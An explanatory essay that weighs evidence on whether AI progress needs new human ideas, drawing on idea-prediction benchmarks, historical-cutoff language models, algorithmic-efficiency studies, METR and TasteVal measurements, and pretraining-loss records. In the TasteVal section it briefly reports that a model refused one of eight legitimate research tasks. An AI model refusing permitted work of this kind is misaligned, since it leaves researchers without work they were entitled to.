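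They started from 17,839 papers in eight fields, including physics, economics and biology. For each one, a Gemini model picked two cited papers whose ideas the later paper had combined and explained the connection. Another model rewrote the explanation as an insight that did not mention the later paper. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for similarity to this insight. A score of 3 or 4 means the prediction shares only the topic, 5 or 6 means it overlaps in part but misses something central, and 7 or 8 means it is a strong match.

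| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate the real insights | 5.01 |
| GIANTS-4B (Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning) | 5.97 |

He-Yueya and colleagues trained GIANTS-4B by having Qwen3-4B write eight predictions for each pair of parent papers and rewarding those that a judge found closest to the real insight. The 10,335 training examples all came from language research before July 2023, but scores rose in every field, including quantitative biology, where the average went from 5.17 to 6.65. Two doctoral students compared 30 pairs of predictions and, excluding ties, judged GIANTS-4B's prediction closer to the real insight than Qwen3-4B's about 90% of the time.

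Training can therefore make a small model much better at anticipating human ideas, even outside the field it was trained on. The comparison with Gemini is less impressive because GIANTS-4B was trained on this exact task and the Gemini models were not. Style alone probably does not explain the gain, since a model trained to imitate the same insights improved much less. GIANTS-4B's average score is still in the range where a prediction misses something central.

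Qwen3-4B could also have been trained on many of the test papers. They date from July 2023 to January 2026, later than the fine-tuning examples, but *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-4B's training data as extending to 2025. If having seen the papers helped much, though, the far larger Gemini models should have done better than they did.

People had also already chosen the parent papers. Picking the right pair from 10,000 papers takes about 26 bits of information, which Priced Guidance would count as guidance but this test supplies without counting. Swanson's connection, for example, is easy to see once someone has put the two groups of medical papers side by side.

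### Hassabis's 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, according to the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He suggests training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would accept success as proof of artificial general intelligence.

Testing a current model on past discoveries would prove little, because its training data includes the outcomes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment with an open-weight model of 20 billion parameters. The model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, for example Einstein's relativity or the older ether theory of Hendrik Lorentz. It was right 87% of the time when the theories kept their usual names and 48% when the researchers renamed everything, where guessing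 would give 50%. It always got relativity right, even after the renaming, because it could recognise the formula 1/√(1 − *v*²) whatever the symbols were called. Accuracy also fell on two episodes that the researchers had made up, so memory may not explain the whole drop, and meaningful names seem to help in themselves.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail Hassabis's test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) follows Einstein's account of discovery, in which a thinker leaps from experience to a theory's basic assumptions and then deduces the consequences. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy grants that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not that it could find them. Models learn by correcting errors, and Newton's theory left almost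 none to correct in Einstein's day. It fitted the observations extremely well, apart from a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers blamed on an unseen planet. A system built to reduce errors would have added the planet too, whereas Einstein imagined what a falling person would feel. Zahavy doubts that a system trained on text can do the same.

The argument overlooks that Einstein had an error to work on, which was a contradiction between theories rather than a bad fit to data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system that checks theories against each other could notice this contradiction without new observations. The AI systems that settled mathematical conjectures in 2026 also had no observations to learn from.

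The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same in 1907. In 1911 he used that idea to predict that gravity bends light. A complete library of 1911 would therefore contain much of the leap that Zahavy thinks machines cannot make, so a 1906 cutoff would test it better.

### Language models trained only on old text

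Several groups have begun to train the kind of model that Hassabis's test needs. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes an early one trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. It cost about $1,440 to train, and its writing was convincing in period style but not very coherent. Later models of this kind are larger but still far behind current models. The table gives their scores on a set of fairly easy multiple-choice science questions, as measured by Luo and colleagues.

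| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of these questions assume later knowledge, which is unfair to the older models. But the main problem is a shortage of text. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, while Meta used nearly 280 times as many for Llama 3. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one set of digitised library books, and only 0.13% comes from a set of scientific papers. The text is in English, so it would leave out most of Einstein's early work, which appeared in German.

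Standard machine transcriptions of old texts are also poor. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found in *Introducing talkie* that a model learned from them only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

So far these models have rediscovered very little. Levine and colleagues tested models trained on text from before 1931. They gave the models a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small step beyond its training text,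 which contained no programs. Performance improved slowly with model size.

Talkie is much worse at predicting the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's output described a second world war as unlikely and had steamships linking London and New York in ten days in 2026. The fastest liners of 1930 already made the crossing in about five days, so the model seems to have repeated older writing rather than extended the trends of the time.

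Later text may also enter the training data because a library recorded the wrong date for a book or a modern editor added an introduction. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its training text should stop in 1930. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some later data, and its developer trained a stricter version.

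Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words from the old source text and a short list of common function words, but Claude still wrote many of the questions.

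These problems make both success and failure on the test hard to interpret. If a model with leaked knowledge produced general relativity, nobody could be sure it had worked the theory out, and failure by a model that struggles with easy science questions would not show what stronger models could do.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They also suggest more modest targets than relativity, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on photocopying. By testing many targets of varying difficulty and counting the bits of help a model needs to reach each one, researchers could see gradual progress that a single pass-or-fail test would miss.

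## Who supplies the ideas for better AI systems

If AI needs new human ideas to keep improving, the history of AI research should contain evidence of it. Every system described so far used methods that people designed, but that does not establish how much of the improvement came from those methods or whether people must keep inventing them.

### Where past gains came from

Developers can improve a language model with more computing power, better data or better methods. To compare better methods with more computing power, researchers estimate how much computation a method saves. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain.

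Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This means the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, according to *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025). Developers also increased the computation they used about ten-million-fold over a similar period. Counted in factors of ten, better methods contributed about four and more computation contributed seven, so methods account for a little under 40% of the combined gain.

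That share is in line with older work. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, but warned that the estimates were probably optimistic because people tend to study problems where progress is fast.

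The figure of 22,000 is a residual, meaning that all progress not explained by extra computation is attributed to methods. It does not identify the ideas responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, undid one innovation at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most innovations gave less than a twofold gain. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over a pre-2017 design, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

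Two ideas turned out to help more in larger training runs. One is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It can refer directly to every earlier token, whereas its main predecessor, the LSTM, reads tokens in order and carries forward a summary. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a better one. The other idea is how to divide the computation for training between a larger model and more text. Developers following advice from 2020 used too much of it on model size, and DeepMind researchers corrected the advice in 2022. The table gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for a training run of the size typical of notable models in 2023, which is far smaller than the largest runs of that year.

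| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total accounted for | 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. It also falls short of the 22,000 figure by a factor of 6.5.

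Better data may fill part of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a study in which one carefully filtered collection of web text was ten times as efficient as older ones. They also cite a September 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

It helps the sceptic's case that two human ideas explain so much. But the Transformer's advantage kept growing for years after its publication because developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers trained on ever larger budgets. The methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a plain Transformer. A measured trend of "algorithmic progress" can therefore continue for some time after new ideas have stopped.

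The dependence on scale also limits what a new idea can achieve, whoever has it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case in which capability *C* depends on the quality of the algorithms, *A*, and the training computation, *T*:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

If *A* is 10 and *T* is 5, *C* is 25. Raising *A* to 100 leaves *C* at 25. The better algorithms help only when *T* exceeds 10, and at *T* = 20 they double *C* from 200 to 400. In such a world, a machine that produced many good ideas would be of little use without more chips. The paper adds that real algorithms may favour large scales only because researchers knew that budgets were growing and looked for methods that suited them. In that case, researchers short of computing power might find different kinds of ideas.

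### Harder ideas and general methods

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain progress in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chipmakers had kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The research effort needed had therefore doubled about once a decade. The economists also found declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

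If AI follows this pattern, a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress, as the moderate version of the claim implies. But the pattern is about how much research gets done, not whether people or AI systems do it. Training many more human scientists takes decades, whereas a company can run more copies of a model as soon as it has the chips.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that AI researchers have repeatedly overrated their own ideas. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made early gains by building their knowledge of the subject into their systems. General methods of search and learning later overtook these systems as computation became cheaper. One example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games.

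Sutton's argument only partly undermines the claim that AI needs new human ideas. It applies to ideas about a subject, such as how to play a good opening, but people also came up with methods such as self-play and the Transformer. Sutton thinks people should stop building their own knowledge into machines and concentrate on how machines learn, so people would still supply the methods. In *AI scientists on scientific taste*, biotechbio agrees with Sutton about work that a machine can verify, but expects human taste to remain important in open-ended work.

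### Savings that machines have found

Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by proposing changes and testing them, has slightly sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation takes up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to its computers, recovering 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

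If methods double in efficiency every eight months, a 1% saving equals three or four days of ordinary progress. That is useful at Google's scale, and the search took days where engineers would have needed months. But engineers set the problem that the machine solved, by choosing the operation and supplying the test of speed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the cost of human and machine ideas on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. Two of the most active contributors said most of their time went on ideas that failed.

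METR then gave six models the already highly tuned program and up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, so a human with the same budget would probably have done better. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable but found many unoriginal. The six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later models do much better on a different test.

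### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the ability to choose good experiments from the ability to program them. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, pretraining language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The task details are secret so that no model can learn the answers.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The researcher then decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

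Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then gave them the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and find when the stronger one first reached it. If an expert reaches a final score after 40 hours of computing and a model passes that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. They combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a fourfold advantage on one task and none on another average to a multiplier of two. For the newest models, they make the comparison through an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result. This keeps the measure usable when a model is far above or below the experts.

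Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding it for everyone hardly changed the model's score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result.

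Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the literature and classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. A solution could be

- tuned, if it followed an existing recipe;
- composed, if it joined existing parts in a new way;
- modified, if it changed the structure of a part;
- invented, if it contained a part that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. More efficient runs tended to contain more composed and modified solutions. The experts' solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Because the experts invented nothing either, the models' lack of invention doesn't strongly support the sceptic. People and models both did well by recombining known parts. An idea like the Transformer, whose value grows with scale, would also be hard to recognise on a single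 chip in 40 hours.

The test leaves out the choice of problem, which may be the most important part of research judgment. It also supplies a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The best experts were also better at judging results. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment to check a result.

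### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the average penalty a base model receives for its predictions on text it has not seen. OpenAI measures it on part of its own code and reports it as log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity used in the experiments on model collapse. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

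In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

The comparison depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company's progress in those years came mainly from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company did not correct for this, early progress would look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape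 of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reaches a similar conclusion from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI solved its technical problems, then applied a backlog of human ideas using computing power that was already available. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is proven.

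The record is therefore weak evidence that machines have replaced human ideas in pretraining so far. Pachocki expects that to change. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, because AI made a similar jump in mathematics and because deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. His colleague Boaz Barak describes the feedback loop behind this forecast, in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with lower loss are better at finding more such ideas.

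When AI models find ideas for building better models, the loop resembles Turing's atomic pile, in which one idea can set off many more. The loop dies down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the models' ability to find them. Mathematics is also an imperfect guide to AI research, because a model can check a proof without a training run, but testing many pretraining ideas requires one.

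### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR found stronger signs of a contribution from AI at Anthropic, where it had access to internal information. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic removed some key evidence from the public version, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully assess the conclusion.

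The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes another cause for the speedup, the training of reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this training, and coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. nostalgebraist argues that if AI assistance had added to the gain from reasoning, the speed of progress should have doubled twice, but at each company it doubled only once.

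Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support. It found faster progress on three of four measures and linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Both causes could be at work, since reasoning models are better research assistants. The public data cannot separate them, and METR has seen internal evidence that its critics have not.

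### What people still supply

Companies still pay experts to write problems and rules for grading the answers. For HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test of medical conversations, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria. A model can then apply the criteria to any number of answers, so developers don't have to pay doctors to grade each one.

A start-up called Taste Labs sells a similar service for design. newmoney's Thais Castello Branco reports that about 1,000 creative professionals grade and rank material for the company, which works with leading AI developers and has revenue of tens of millions of dollars. This demand suggests that human judgment is still valuable where no computer can mark the answer. But the company assumes that taste is a form of pattern recognition that a model can learn. If that is right, developers will need less human grading as their models learn from it.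 A grader trained this way would still have the same limit as any biased verifier, and people's tastes change.

AI models can already replace some of the human input used in training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, replaced human ratings of harmful answers with a model's judgments, guided by a short list of principles that people had written. Absolute Zero had a model write its own programming problems. In both cases, people still supplied a small set of rules, but instead of thousands of examples.

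The day-to-day work of research is moving to machines more quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff.

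The company nevertheless describes people as central to AI development. Its figures are consistent with that description, since agents still fail at most of the longer tasks. The report also measures only how well agents complete tasks, not whether they choose the right ones. But both success rates at least doubled in seven months, which is also consistent with the view that people are being replaced.

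Choosing a research direction is the part of AI development that machines have taken over least. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Ziyu Chen and two co-authors, 2026) found that strong models propose reasonable ideas, but from a narrower range than people do and with different emphases. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The right answer was the one that experienced researchers preferred after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The test has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

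Agreement with experts is a reasonable standard for judging proposals that nobody has yet carried out, but it can penalize good proposals that go against expert opinion. Most specialists believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so a model that recommended looking for a counterexample would have lost marks on such a test.
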